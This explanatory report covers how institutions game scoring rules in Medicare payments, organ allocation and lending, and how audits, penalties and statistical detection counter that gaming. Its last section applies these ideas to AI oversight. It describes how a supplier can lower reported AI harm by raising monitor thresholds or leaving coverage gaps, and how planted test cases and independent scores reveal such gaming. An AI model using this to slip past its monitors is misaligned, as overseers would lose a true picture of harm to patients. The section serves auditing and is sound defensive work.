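Dropping an input to prevent upcoding can encourage selection, which harms the patients whom the input described. Suppose malnourished people cost $4,000 a year more than the remaining inputs predict. Without the malnutrition input, an insurer loses that sum on each of them, so it has a reason to design benefits that attract other people.

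### When to keep an input that institutions can change

Regulators often decide what to drop by asking which inputs are easiest to manipulate. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, argue that this test is not enough. In their model, the score is a weighted sum of inputs, and the cost of changing an input rises with the square of the change, so each further step costs more than the last. If an input has weight *w*, and *k* measures how easy it is to change, the institution's best response is:

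change in the input = *k* × *w*

change in the score = *k* × *w*²

Halving the weight cuts the inflation of the score to a quarter, because the institution changes its behavior half as much and each unit of change counts half as much. Setting the weight slightly below its best-fitting value hardly affects predictive accuracy. A regulator that expects manipulation therefore does better with somewhat lower weights than with the best-fitting ones.

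Analysts can lower all the weights together with ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. It has a single setting, which controls how strongly it shrinks them. Kaur and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains when a regulator keeps some inputs, drops the others and chooses this setting well. Three terms determine the limit:

- the manipulation that the regulator avoids by dropping inputs, which lowers the error
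- the information lost with those inputs that the remaining ones cannot supply, which raises it
- the differences in how easy the remaining inputs are to change, which also raise it.

The last term arises because ridge regression applies the same penalty strength to every input. If some inputs are easy to change and others are hard, it shrinks the weights on the easy ones too little or the weights on the hard ones too much. A group of informative diagnoses that are all about equally easy to add may therefore be worth keeping at a reduced weight. A diagnosis much easier to add than the rest is a better candidate for removal, especially if a more reliable input carries most of the same information.

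### A simulation of Medicare payments

Kronick and colleagues examined a proposal to remove the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to extra coding in Medicare Advantage. Kaur and colleagues compared this approach with their own in a simulation of 5,000 beneficiaries. They generated the diagnoses from a national survey in which people reported their own health and had no financial reason to exaggerate. Of the 115 conditions in the V28 model, 30 occurred in the simulated population. Kaur's group then inflated the diagnoses to match the coding patterns that Kronick's group had found among insurers.

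A rule that used 25 of the 30 conditions, with reduced weights, had a squared error about 40 per cent lower than ridge regression on all 30. It also did better than the rule that removed the ten groups. The 25-condition rule kept all six of the groups that occurred in the data. A rule with 20 conditions was very slightly more accurate and still kept some of those six groups.

This is a reason to doubt that the most inflated diagnoses should always be removed, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in Medicare. The simulated insurers responded exactly as the model assumes, and the researchers calculated patients' costs from V28's own published weights. They also assumed that the regulator knows how easy each diagnosis is to add and that this ease is the same for every insurer, although real insurers differ widely in how much they code. The 85 absent conditions include rare ones, whose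 patients may depend most on the formula recognising their illness. The simulation covers a single round, so insurers had no time to find new diagnoses to add.

### When the regulator has to guess

If a regulator knew exactly how much institutions would inflate a score, it could keep the same weights and subtract the inflation. Kaur and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with one input. The best-fitting weight is 1, and the ease of manipulation, *k*, is known only to be between 0.5 and 2.5. With a weight of 1, the inflation equals *k*, so the regulator subtracts the midpoint, 1.5. The result can be off by as much as 1, which makes the worst squared error 1 as well.

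Alternatively, the regulator can halve the weight and subtract nothing. It loses some accuracy even if nobody games, but less inflation remains:

worst error = (1 − ½)² + (2.5 × ¼)² = 41/64, or about 0.64

| Actual ease of manipulation | Error with a fixed deduction | Error with half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The deduction works better than halving the weight if the guess is good, which here means the true value is between about 0.95 and 2.25. Halving the weight protects against a bad guess. A regulator can also do both. With half the weight and a deduction of 0.375, the worst error falls to about 0.31.

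The same arithmetic applies when the uncertainty comes from differences between institutions. Medicare's flat coding adjustment applies the same deduction to every insurer, but no single deduction fits them all. Lower weights narrow the gap between insurers that inflate a little and those that inflate a lot.

In another of the paper's examples, a second input is harder to manipulate and has a correlation of 0.98 with the first. A rule that drops the first input and uses the second at a reduced weight has a worst error of 0.17, compared with 0.24 for a ridge rule that keeps both. Regulators will rarely find such a close substitute. Some health policy researchers have proposed adding patient surveys to Medicare's formula, which would at least mean that insurers no longer supplied all of the information.

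### Paying people in Kenya to fool an app

Most of this theory rests on simulated gaming, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a rule against people who were trying to beat it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The app imitated lending apps common in Kenya, which use patterns in calls and texts to decide whom to lend to.

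In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which let the researchers observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen activity, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate that ten extra texts a week cost a participant the equivalent of about 2 US cents, ten extra outgoing calls 24 cents, and ten extra incoming calls 55 cents.

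The researchers used these costs to build rules that accounted for expected manipulation, and compared them with ordinary rules fitted only to normal behaviour. In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, having a high income or scoring well on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly decided which rule a participant faced and whether to reveal it. Those who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed how each activity would affect their payment. Everyone who took part in a weekly challenge and uploaded data received at least 50 shillings (Björkegren and colleagues 2026, online appendix).

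The ordinary rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted 0.40 shillings for each text sent. The new rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.11 shillings and ignored incoming texts. It also made a small deduction for evening texts, which were harder to manipulate. The new rule thus removed one input and reduced the weights on others, much as Kaur and colleagues recommend.

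The table gives the typical error in payments across all the traits that the app tried to guess (the root mean squared error):

| | Rule hidden | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that anticipates manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Among participants who saw the rule, rules that anticipated manipulation had 11 per cent less error than ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was 5 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. On normal behaviour, the new rules were slightly less accurate than the ordinary ones, as the theory predicts.

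The experiment is the best evidence here that a regulator can account for gaming when designing a rule, because it measured how people responded to rules that determined real payments. But phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in participants' incomes, so even the better rule was a poor guide to who was rich. The model also overestimated how effectively people would game the ordinary rules once they were published, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the new rules, $4.02, was much closer to the actual error.

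Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the simpler policy of excluding the behaviours that were easiest to change. The resulting rules were harder to manipulate but lost useful information, and in extreme cases none of the remaining behaviours was predictive enough to use.

A hospital regulator would struggle to repeat the experiment, because that would mean paying randomly chosen hospitals to add diagnoses. It could instead ask people who know the work to estimate the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and research staff, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in the online appendix, a rule for income based on the guesses achieves about four fifths of the improvement predicted with measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement. A regulator could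 also estimate costs from how institutions responded to earlier changes, such as V28.

### Priority scores without categories

Reducing an input's weight makes every change to that input less valuable. But when a rule sorts people into categories, much of the reward for gaming comes from crossing a boundary, as when a pump moves a heart patient from Status 3 to Status 2. A continuous score removes this jump by ranking patients by their total points. A treatment worth two points then moves a patient past only those who were less than two points ahead.

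Under a continuous score, however, any patient may still gain a place or two from a slightly worse test result, whereas a patient in the middle of a category had nothing to gain from one. Continuous scores therefore replace a strong incentive for the few near a boundary with a weak one for everybody. Anagnostides and colleagues welcome the removal of the jumps but note that the inputs can still be manipulated, and they recommend relying more on inputs that centres cannot easily change.

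The United States has ranked lung candidates by a continuous score since 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and the revised ones:

| Part of the lung score | Original share | Revised share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival for a year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival for five years after one | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15% | 14.2% |
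| Being a child or having donated an organ | 25% | 23.6% |
| Distance between the hospitals | 10% | 15% |

A centre can do little about a patient's height, age or distance from the donor, but it can more easily influence the estimates of survival, because they depend partly on facts that it reports, such as how much oxygen the patient needs. Centres can also still ask a review board for extra points, through an exception process like the one that now decides so many heart listings.

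Early studies found that transplants rose and deaths on the waiting list fell after the lung score began, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). Since then, the dispute has been about organ procurement organisations bypassing the ranking, rather than centres inflating patients' rankings. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that out-of-sequence allocation had risen since the score was introduced. On 20 November the OPTN board voted to give distance more weight, hoping that shorter journeys would give organisations less reason to skip the list.

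The case for urgency was weaker than it looked, because records showed that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was already falling in September (OPTN, 2025). A later fall would therefore not by itself show that the new weights worked. The modelling was also hurried. According to the board's summary (OPTN, November 2025), it linked a weight above 15 per cent for distance with more deaths on the waiting list, which is a reason not to exceed that weight.

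The revised score slightly reduces what a centre can gain by exaggerating a patient's illness, since the medical parts now carry about 6 per cent less weight. But it also gives fewer points to patients who are hard to match. The director of a tissue-matching laboratory objected that nobody had modelled the effect on patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation "strongly opposes" the change, according to its *OPTN Comment Library*, and the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, set out to gather more than 500 public comments. The board had adopted the new weights under its emergency powers, so they were already in force while OPTN collected comments in July 2026.

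Hearts were due to follow. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) described a points system covering urgency, biology, access and distance, without the hard boundaries of the six statuses. According to OPTN (2025), HRSA ordered it to pause this work in July 2025, mainly because organs were being allocated out of sequence, but members of the heart committee objected that solutions designed for kidneys might not suit hearts.

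The committee also discussed a more modest change, a statistical score for urgency, similar to MELD, that OPTN could use within the existing statuses. Analysts at SRTR had begun work on it (OPTN, July 2025). The score would keep the boundaries between statuses but make it harder to cross them through the choice of treatment alone, though how much harder would depend on whether it counted pumps.

France went further in January 2018, when it began ranking heart candidates by a national score instead of rules that gave urgent status largely according to treatment. The score's urgency component uses blood tests for strain on the heart and for liver and kidney function. As with MELD, these tests are harder to alter than a treatment plan. Short-term mechanical support still earns points, as in the United States, because patients who really need it are at high risk of dying. Removing those points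 would make the score harder to game but would underrate some of the sickest patients.

### Keeping the rule secret

All these designs are for cases where institutions know the rule. Hiding the rule can also work, at least briefly. In Kenya, the ordinary rules were considerably more accurate when participants couldn't see them. Participants then had to guess what a high earner's phone use looked like, and they mostly guessed wrong. Only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that a hidden rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when the rule was published.

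But each challenge lasted only a week, and the researchers prevented participants from learning a rule and then facing it again when it was hidden. Someone with more time can do much better. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate data and studied a lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. A large insurer could learn as much from its ordinary payment records, without setting up any false accounts.

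Companies often combine secrecy with regular refitting, so that whatever people learn about a rule soon goes out of date. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with their Kenyan estimates. After about four rounds, the refitted rules were nearly as good as rules designed to account for manipulation, but then the refitted rules got worse. Those predicting intelligence ended up worse than before any refitting.

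Secrecy also harms honest subjects, who cannot check a decision or challenge a rule they cannot see. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. In the lung dispute, the laboratory director could point out a gap in the modelling only because OPTN had published the weights. In the Kenyan experiment, publishing the ordinary rules raised the error by 23 per cent, whereas switching to the new rules and publishing those raised it by only 9.3 per cent. That smaller increase seems worth accepting where people have a strong claim to an explanation, as patients waiting for an organ do.

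### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A regulator can publish a rule and still make its cutoff less sharp. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 60, acceptance was worth 1, each added point reduced the payoff by 0.1, and gaming led to wrong acceptances in 10 per cent of all cases.

Suppose the regulator instead holds a lottery for scores between 54 and 66, with the chance of acceptance rising steadily from zero to 100 per cent. This spreads the reward for a higher score over many points, as a continuous score does in a ranking. Each added point now raises the chance of acceptance by 8.3 percentage points, so it is worth 0.083 but still costs 0.1, and nobody gains by adding any. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lottery wrongly accepts 1.5 per cent of cases and wrongly rejects the same share.

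The result depends on the cost of gaming. An institution that pays only 0.05 a point will raise its cases to 66 to avoid the lottery, so the regulator would have to widen the range of scores decided by lottery and accept more mistakes. The number of honest subjects whose cases are decided by chance would then depend on the institutions with the lowest gaming costs.

Uncertainty about how much an input is worth is a weaker deterrent. It discourages people who dislike risk, as Björkegren and colleagues note, but someone who cares only about the average outcome responds as if the average were certain. Suppose adding a diagnosis costs $500 and brings in either nothing or $2,000, with equal odds and a separate draw for each patient. One doctor might hesitate, but an insurer that adds 10,000 such diagnoses can expect to gain $5 million, give or take about $100,000. If a single draw set the value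 for all patients, the insurer would face a real risk, but so would honest insurers.

A published lottery is easier to defend than a secret rule because rejected applicants can check the odds. It still treats two people with the same score differently, which may be tolerable when a regulator is choosing files to inspect but is much harder to explain to a patient who qualifies for a liver and loses the draw.

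## Audits, penalties and statistical detection

Better scoring rules reduce what an institution gains by changing an input. An audit puts the remaining gain at risk by checking the input against evidence the institution does not control. Regulators can check only a small share of cases, so the effect of audits depends on how often they check and how much an institution loses if they find a discrepancy.

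### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an institution gains *G* by gaming one case. The regulator audits cases at random with probability *p*, and an audit always detects gaming. The institution must then repay *G* and pay a fine of *F*. If it cares only about money, gaming pays as long as:

*G* > *p* × (*G* + *F*)

Without a fine, this becomes *G* > *pG*, which is true whenever *p* is below 1. Repayment alone therefore never deters gaming unless the regulator audits every case, and even then the institution only breaks even. With fewer audits, the fine has to reach:

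*F* = *G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

| Share of cases audited | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

A diabetes diagnosis is worth about $2,250 a year to a Medicare Advantage insurer. If auditors check one diagnosis in 20, the fine needed to deter a false one is about $42,750. If they also miss half of the false diagnoses they check, the chance of catching one falls to 2.5 per cent and the fine has to be 39 times the gain.

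Such fines also apply to honest mistakes. The expected penalty for each mistake equals the gain from it, so on average the fines only recover what the mistakes brought in. But a small clinic with one bad chart could owe $45,000 while a neighbour with the same error rate owes nothing, and a judge may well find that disproportionate.

Economists have studied random audits since the 1970s, and computer scientists have more recently studied them as "selective verification". Anagnostides and colleagues cite both lines of work and conclude that a few checks can align incentives remarkably well. This depends on a heavy loss for those who are caught.

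In the research on audits in strategic classification that Zapzalka and colleagues summarise, the decision-maker announces an audit policy, uncovers the true inputs of a limited number of subjects and penalises those who misreported. A sensible policy would audit more often where misreporting is more profitable. With a fixed fine of $10,000, auditing about 5 per cent of cases is enough to deter an insurer from adding a false diagnosis worth $500, but deterring one worth $10,000 requires auditing half the cases.

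Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits for heart transplants, with a penalty if a review board finds no clinical justification for a device. Auditors would judge the treatment as well as the chart, so they could detect treatment escalation even when the chart is accurate. The best evidence on such audits comes from ordinary hospitals.

### Medicare's audits of hospital stays

In 2011 Medicare told four private firms, known as recovery audit contractors, to look for unnecessary hospital stays. Each firm covered its own region and kept 9 to 12.5 per cent of the payments it corrected. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually read the patient's records. Of the manual reviews in 2011, 37 per cent found an overpayment, 6 per cent an underpayment and 57 per cent no error. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4 per cent of all admissions.

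*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared hospitals on either side of the borders between the firms' regions, because the firms chose their targets and a simple comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. For example, the local firm audited 1.44 per cent of stays at one Oklahoma hospital, while the rate at hospitals within 100 miles across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42 per cent. To remove the influence of a hospital's own conduct on its audit rate, Shi predicted that rate from the audits of other hospitals in the same state.

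For each extra percentage point of a hospital's stays that the firms audited in 2011, its admissions were 1.9 per cent lower by 2012. Medicare recovered about $2.60 for each dollar it spent on audits, but Shi puts the total saving at about $24, with 89 per cent of it coming from admissions that the audits deterred. These figures allow for a 2014 settlement in which Medicare returned much of the money it had reclaimed. Without the settlement, the saving would have been $29 and the share from deterrence 72 per cent.

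Hospitals did not face a fine for each wrong claim, but repaying the money still penalized them because they had already spent money on treating the patient. Suppose a stay brings in $10,000 and costs the hospital $8,000. The hospital gains $2,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $8,000 if an auditor takes it back. In the formula, that loss is equivalent to a fine of four times the gain, so auditing 20 per cent of such stays would be enough to cancel the expected gain.

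Adding a false diagnosis code costs a hospital almost nothing, so having to repay the money leaves it little worse off than if it had never added the code. Shi's findings therefore apply better to audits of unnecessary treatment than to audits of upcoding, although hospitals that faced more audits also recorded fewer diagnoses per admission.

The audit rates were mostly well below 20 per cent, so this arithmetic does not fully explain the response either. Many of the unnecessary admissions were probably mistakes. Before the audits, hospitals had little reason to correct errors that earned them money. Admissions fell gradually over two years and stayed low after Medicare scaled back the audits, whereas crackdowns on fraud tend to reduce spending almost at once. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that checks whether a stay meets an insurer's rules.

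Compliance was expensive. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on administration, mostly in a single burst in 2011.

Shi also looked for harm to patients, using a 2013 rule that exempted a stay from these audits if the patient's time in hospital spanned two midnights. Patients who arrive at the emergency department just after midnight are less likely to qualify than those who arrive just before, so hospitals had more reason to hesitate to admit them. In Florida, the rule reduced admissions of patients who arrived after midnight by 0.7 percentage points and increased the use of observation by the same amount. For patients of medium severity, the chance of admission fell by up to a quarter, but they returned to hospital within 30 days no more often than before. Medicare also pays for observation, so higher outpatient spending may have offset some of the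 savings on admissions.

### Audits of Medicare Advantage insurers

CMS audits Medicare Advantage insurers by asking for the medical records of a sample of members and checking whether they support the diagnoses behind its payments. For years this was a weak threat. CMS (2025) acknowledged that its last significant recovery came from an audit of payments for 2007. In May 2025 it announced a large expansion:

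| | Before | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' contracts audited for each payment year | About 60 | All eligible, about 550 |
| Records checked per contract | 35 | 35 to 200 |
| Medical coders | 40 | About 2,000 |

The agency also planned to use "advanced systems" to flag unsupported diagnoses, which coders would verify by hand. According to HCC Buddy's *550 Plans, Quarterly RADV Audits, Five Months to Submit* (2026), a guide for medical coders, CMS has confirmed that human coders will make every finding of overpayment. This protects insurers from the software's false alarms. But if coders look only at flagged diagnoses, they will miss any false diagnosis that the software did not flag.

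Even 200 records are a tiny part of a large contract, so the amount an insurer repays depends heavily on whether CMS can extrapolate from the sample to the whole contract. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members and has submitted an unsupported diagnosis worth $2,250 for one in ten of them, which brings in $11.25 million. Auditors check 200 members and find 20 unsupported diagnoses. If the insurer repays only the money for those 20, it returns $45,000 and keeps 99.6 per cent of the total. If CMS extrapolates, the insurer owes the full $11.25 million.

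Extrapolation thus has roughly the same effect as auditing every case, though without a fine the insurer is no worse off than if it had been honest. Extrapolation also requires a reasonably large sample, because with an error rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for 35 records and four for 200.

CMS adopted a rule in 2023 that allowed extrapolation, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down on 25 September 2025 in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025) explains that the decision was procedural. CMS had dropped a correction called the fee-for-service adjuster, and its final reasons for doing so did not follow from those it had put out for comment. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* concludes that CMS must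 carry out its current audits without extrapolation and with the adjuster.

The adjuster addresses a real problem. CMS fits its payment formula to Traditional Medicare claims that it has not checked against medical records, so some of those diagnoses are unsupported too. Suppose a disease adds $5,000 to a patient's costs, but ten of every 100 people recorded with it do not have it. The formula will pay only $4,500 per diagnosis. An insurer with the same error rate collects $450,000 for 100 diagnoses, which equals the extra cost of the 90 patients who have the disease. If auditors take back the payments for the ten false diagnoses, the insurer keeps $405,000 and is underpaid by $45,000.

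CMS accepted this argument in 2012, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025). In 2018 it proposed dropping the adjuster, citing a study that found no effect on payments, but abandoned the study after insurers pointed out flaws. CMS's 2023 rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*, quotes an appeals court's statement that neither Congress nor CMS has ever treated an unsupported diagnosis as valid grounds for payment.

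The insurers' argument is sound within its limits, but the adjuster would not reduce the overpayment caused by real illnesses missing from Traditional Medicare's records.

The government appealed in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit scheduled oral argument in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) for 5 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. The audits continue but are well behind schedule. CMS had planned to finish auditing every year up to 2024 by early 2026, but it began the 2020 audits only in March 2026 and the 2021 audits in May (CMS 2026). An insurer that overcharged in 2020 has therefore kept the money for about six years.

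Healthcare Dive reported that the government originally expected the rule to recover $4.7 billion over ten years. That averages $470 million a year, about 2 per cent of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to extra coding in 2026. The audits might save far more by deterring unsupported codes, as the audits of hospital stays deterred admissions.

The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. In September 2026, it found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at two plans, one run by Humana and the other by UnitedHealthcare (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

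### Ranking insurers by their readiness to game

A regulator with few auditors has to decide where to send them. The insurer that reports the most illness is an obvious choice, but it may simply have the sickest members. *Who's Gaming the System?* examines this problem with a model in which each insurer weighs the reward for a higher diagnosis rate against the cost of exaggerating. The cost is multiplied by the insurer's own level of deterrence, λ, so a higher λ means less willingness to game. In the paper's example, the reward equals the reported rate and the basic cost is the square of the exaggeration. The best choice for the insurer is then:

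reported rate = true rate + 1 ÷ (2λ)

The regulator sees only the reported rate. If that is 10 per cent, the true rate could be 5 per cent with a λ of 10, or 9 per cent with a λ of 50, or the insurer could be entirely honest. The data therefore give only a minimum for λ, which the regulator can find by assuming that every diagnosis is false. Ranking insurers by this minimum can put them in the wrong order:

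| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Minimum λ, from the reported rate alone | 5 | 3.7 |
| Rate it would report if the true rate were 5% | 10% | 6.7% |

Insurer 2 looks like the worse offender because it has the lower minimum, but it exaggerates only a third as much as Insurer 1. The last row shows how to recover the correct order. If two insurers had the same members, the one more willing to game would report the higher rate. A regulator can estimate what each would report for the same members by comparing similar people covered by different insurers. This ranks the insurers but doesn't measure how much each one games.

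The method works only if the data include everything that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their health. It also counts every remaining difference as gaming, so an insurer that screened its members unusually well would rank among the worst offenders.

The researchers tested the approach on simulated data with 20 institutions. With seven audits, their best method caught 86 per cent of the five worst offenders, compared with 52 per cent for a standard outlier detector. Choosing seven at random would catch 35 per cent on average. The institutions in this test served very different populations, and when the populations were alike, the method had no advantage over the outlier detector. When the populations differed most, auditing the institutions with the highest payouts did worse than choosing at random. The simulated data also satisfied the method's assumptions, which real insurance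 records may not.

The paper's test on real Medicare data was exploratory. It used records of 37,893 people to rank US states, rather than insurers, by how readily their doctors and hospitals seemed to diagnose uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers then compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved the share of for-profit providers, as one might expect if profit encourages gaming. But only one of the five was statistically significant, and about five of 104 comparisons would be significant by chance. Another limitation is that the data came from Traditional Medicare, where a diabetes diagnosis seldom changes what a doctor earns.

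Zapzalka and colleagues use death rates to estimate how many of an insurer's diagnoses are false. They also tested their method on simulated loan applicants, some of whom found jobs while others only said they had. The share of false reports was 20 per cent, and the estimates stayed close to that regardless of how many applicants found work. A method based only on the rise in reported employment could not tell the two groups apart.

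The method works only if the condition strongly affects the outcome being measured. Suppose researchers can measure a condition's effect on the risk of death to within two percentage points. If the condition raises that risk by 20 points, their estimate of the share of false diagnoses is accurate to within about ten points. If it raises the risk by only two points, the estimate is useless. In the Medicare data, the researchers therefore kept only diagnoses that at least 1 per cent of people had and that raised the risk of death within the year by more than ten points. Morbid obesity, the diagnosis in Aetna's settlement, would probably not qualify.

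Neither method identifies which records are false, so a regulator could use either one to choose which insurers to audit, but not as grounds for a fine. *Who's Gaming the System?* suggests first running the ranking alongside existing audits without acting on it. The auditors' findings would then show whether the highest-ranked insurers had more false records.

### Inspecting at random or by predicted risk

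England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, has tried to predict where inspectors would find problems. Its Intelligent Monitoring tool, introduced in 2013, combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. Each indicator scored 1 for a risk, 2 for an elevated risk and 0 otherwise. The regulator placed each NHS hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) in one of six risk bands, based on its total as a percentage of the worst possible score.

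Because the Commission had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score, researchers could compare predictions with results. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, examined 103 inspections and counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors rated it "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate":

| Risk band before the inspection | Inspections | Performing poorly |
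|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (higher risk) | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| 4 to 6 (lower risk) | 53 | 43 (81%) |

Treating the higher bands as a prediction of poor performance gave the right answer 47.6 per cent of the time. The tool was somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. The 27 inspections in band 1 included six of the 13 that ended in an "Inadequate" rating, whereas 27 chosen at random would have included three or four. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and inspectors who visited only band 1 trusts would have missed the other seven.

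The chief inspector, Mike Richards, defended the tool after the first 18 inspections. He said that hospitals in band 1 tended to provide poorer care, though not in every case (Digital Health, *CQC updates trust risk ratings*). The Commission later replaced the tool with a new system (UKRI, *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*).

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the predictions failed. The tool gave every indicator equal weight, so weak indicators may have obscured strong ones. Most of its data described whole trusts, so one bad department could go unnoticed. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or measured something the indicators did not.

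About four fifths of the inspections found poor performance, so even an accurate tool would have prevented few wasted visits. The researchers suggested that the Commission might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, as Germany does with its transplant centres, or to choose trusts at random. The drawback is that visits are far apart when money is short. *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* found that the average rating was about two years old in 2020 and nearly four years old in 2024.

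Institutions can also game the score that guides inspections. If they know which indicators count and supply the data for some of them, they can try to look safe enough to avoid a visit. Suppose 20 of 100 institutions are gaming and the regulator can audit ten. If it picks the ten with a prediction tool about twice as good as chance, which is slightly better than Intelligent Monitoring was at finding "Inadequate" trusts, about four of them will be gaming.

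| How the regulator chooses ten audits | Gaming institutions found | Chance of an audit without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 2 | 10% |
| All by prediction | 4 | 0% |
| Seven by prediction, three at random | 3.4 | 3.2% |

Auditing only flagged institutions finds the most gaming at first. But no fine, however large, will deter an institution that can tell it will not be flagged. If the regulator chose three audits at random, a fine of 30 times the gain would deter such an institution, and the regulator would still find nearly as many offenders.

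Random audits also reveal what the prediction tool misses, since audits guided by the tool cover only the cases it flags. Medicare has such a check for hospital claims. While the private firms pursued claims their algorithms flagged, a separate programme sampled claims at random to measure how many payments were wrong.

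## Applying these designs to the oversight of AI

Medicare can estimate its wrong payments from a random sample because they are common enough to turn up in one. Harmful behaviour by an AI system may be so rare that a random sample contains almost none, so companies rely on monitors, which can read far more than people can. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. The number of cases the monitor catches can then become a score for the company that runs it.

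### Who controls the count

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to answer patients' messages. The system's supplier runs a monitor and has its own staff check the alerts, and the hospital receives a monthly count of harmful answers.

The supplier decides how suspicious an answer must look before the monitor raises an alert. Raising this threshold immediately lowers the number of alerts. This can be justified, because if the monitor wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of a million harmless answers, staff have 5,000 false alarms to read.

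The supplier also chooses which conversations the monitor covers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Such a gap produces no alerts, so it looks the same as good behaviour.

Someone then has to label each alert as an incident, a near miss or a false alarm. Hospitals have similar discretion when they record whether an infection was present on admission. The supplier wants to keep its contract and the hospital wants to avoid trouble with its regulator, so both gain from a low incident count. The hospital should therefore expect the count to fall over time, whether or not its patients are safer.

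### When reported harm halves

Suppose that one million interactions contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 80 of them. The supplier then makes changes to lower the count:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful interactions | 100 | 90 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 40 |
| Missed | 20 | 50 |
| Share detected | 80% | 44% |
| Harmful cases expected in a random audit of 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

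Reported harm has halved, but actual harm has fallen by only a tenth. The random audit could not reveal this, since it would find no harmful cases about 37 per cent of the time before the changes and 41 per cent afterwards. Even an audit of 200,000 interactions would find, on average, 20 harmful cases before and 18 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Planted test cases take much less work. An auditor inserts 50 purpose-written harmful interactions into the stream the monitor reads. The monitor would catch about 40 of them before the changes and 22 afterwards, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can also estimate the number of harmful interactions each month by dividing the monthly count by the share of planted cases caught, which gives 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 before the changes and 40 ÷ 0.44 = 91 after.

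Testing a monitor with planted cases works only if they are about as hard to detect as the real ones. A supplier that writes the planted cases, or sees the same ones every year, can tune the monitor to catch them while its detection rate for real cases stays at 44 per cent. The auditor should therefore write the cases, keep them secret and replace them regularly.

Auditors can also read the interactions most likely to be harmful. If the supplier has only raised the alert threshold, many of the missed cases will have scores just below it. If the harmful answers have become harder to recognise, the auditor needs a second score that the supplier did not design. Suppose 60 per cent of the missed cases are among the 10,000 unflagged interactions that this second score ranks as most suspicious. Auditors who read those 10,000 would find 12 missed cases before the changes and 30 after. A smaller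 random sample of the rest is still worthwhile, because the second score will also miss some cases.

Incident reports from patients, doctors and other outsiders provide a further check. If outsiders report one harmful interaction in ten, regardless of whether the monitor flagged it, they report ten before the changes, of which the monitor caught eight, and nine afterwards, of which it caught four. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

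estimated total = flagged × reported by outsiders ÷ cases in both groups

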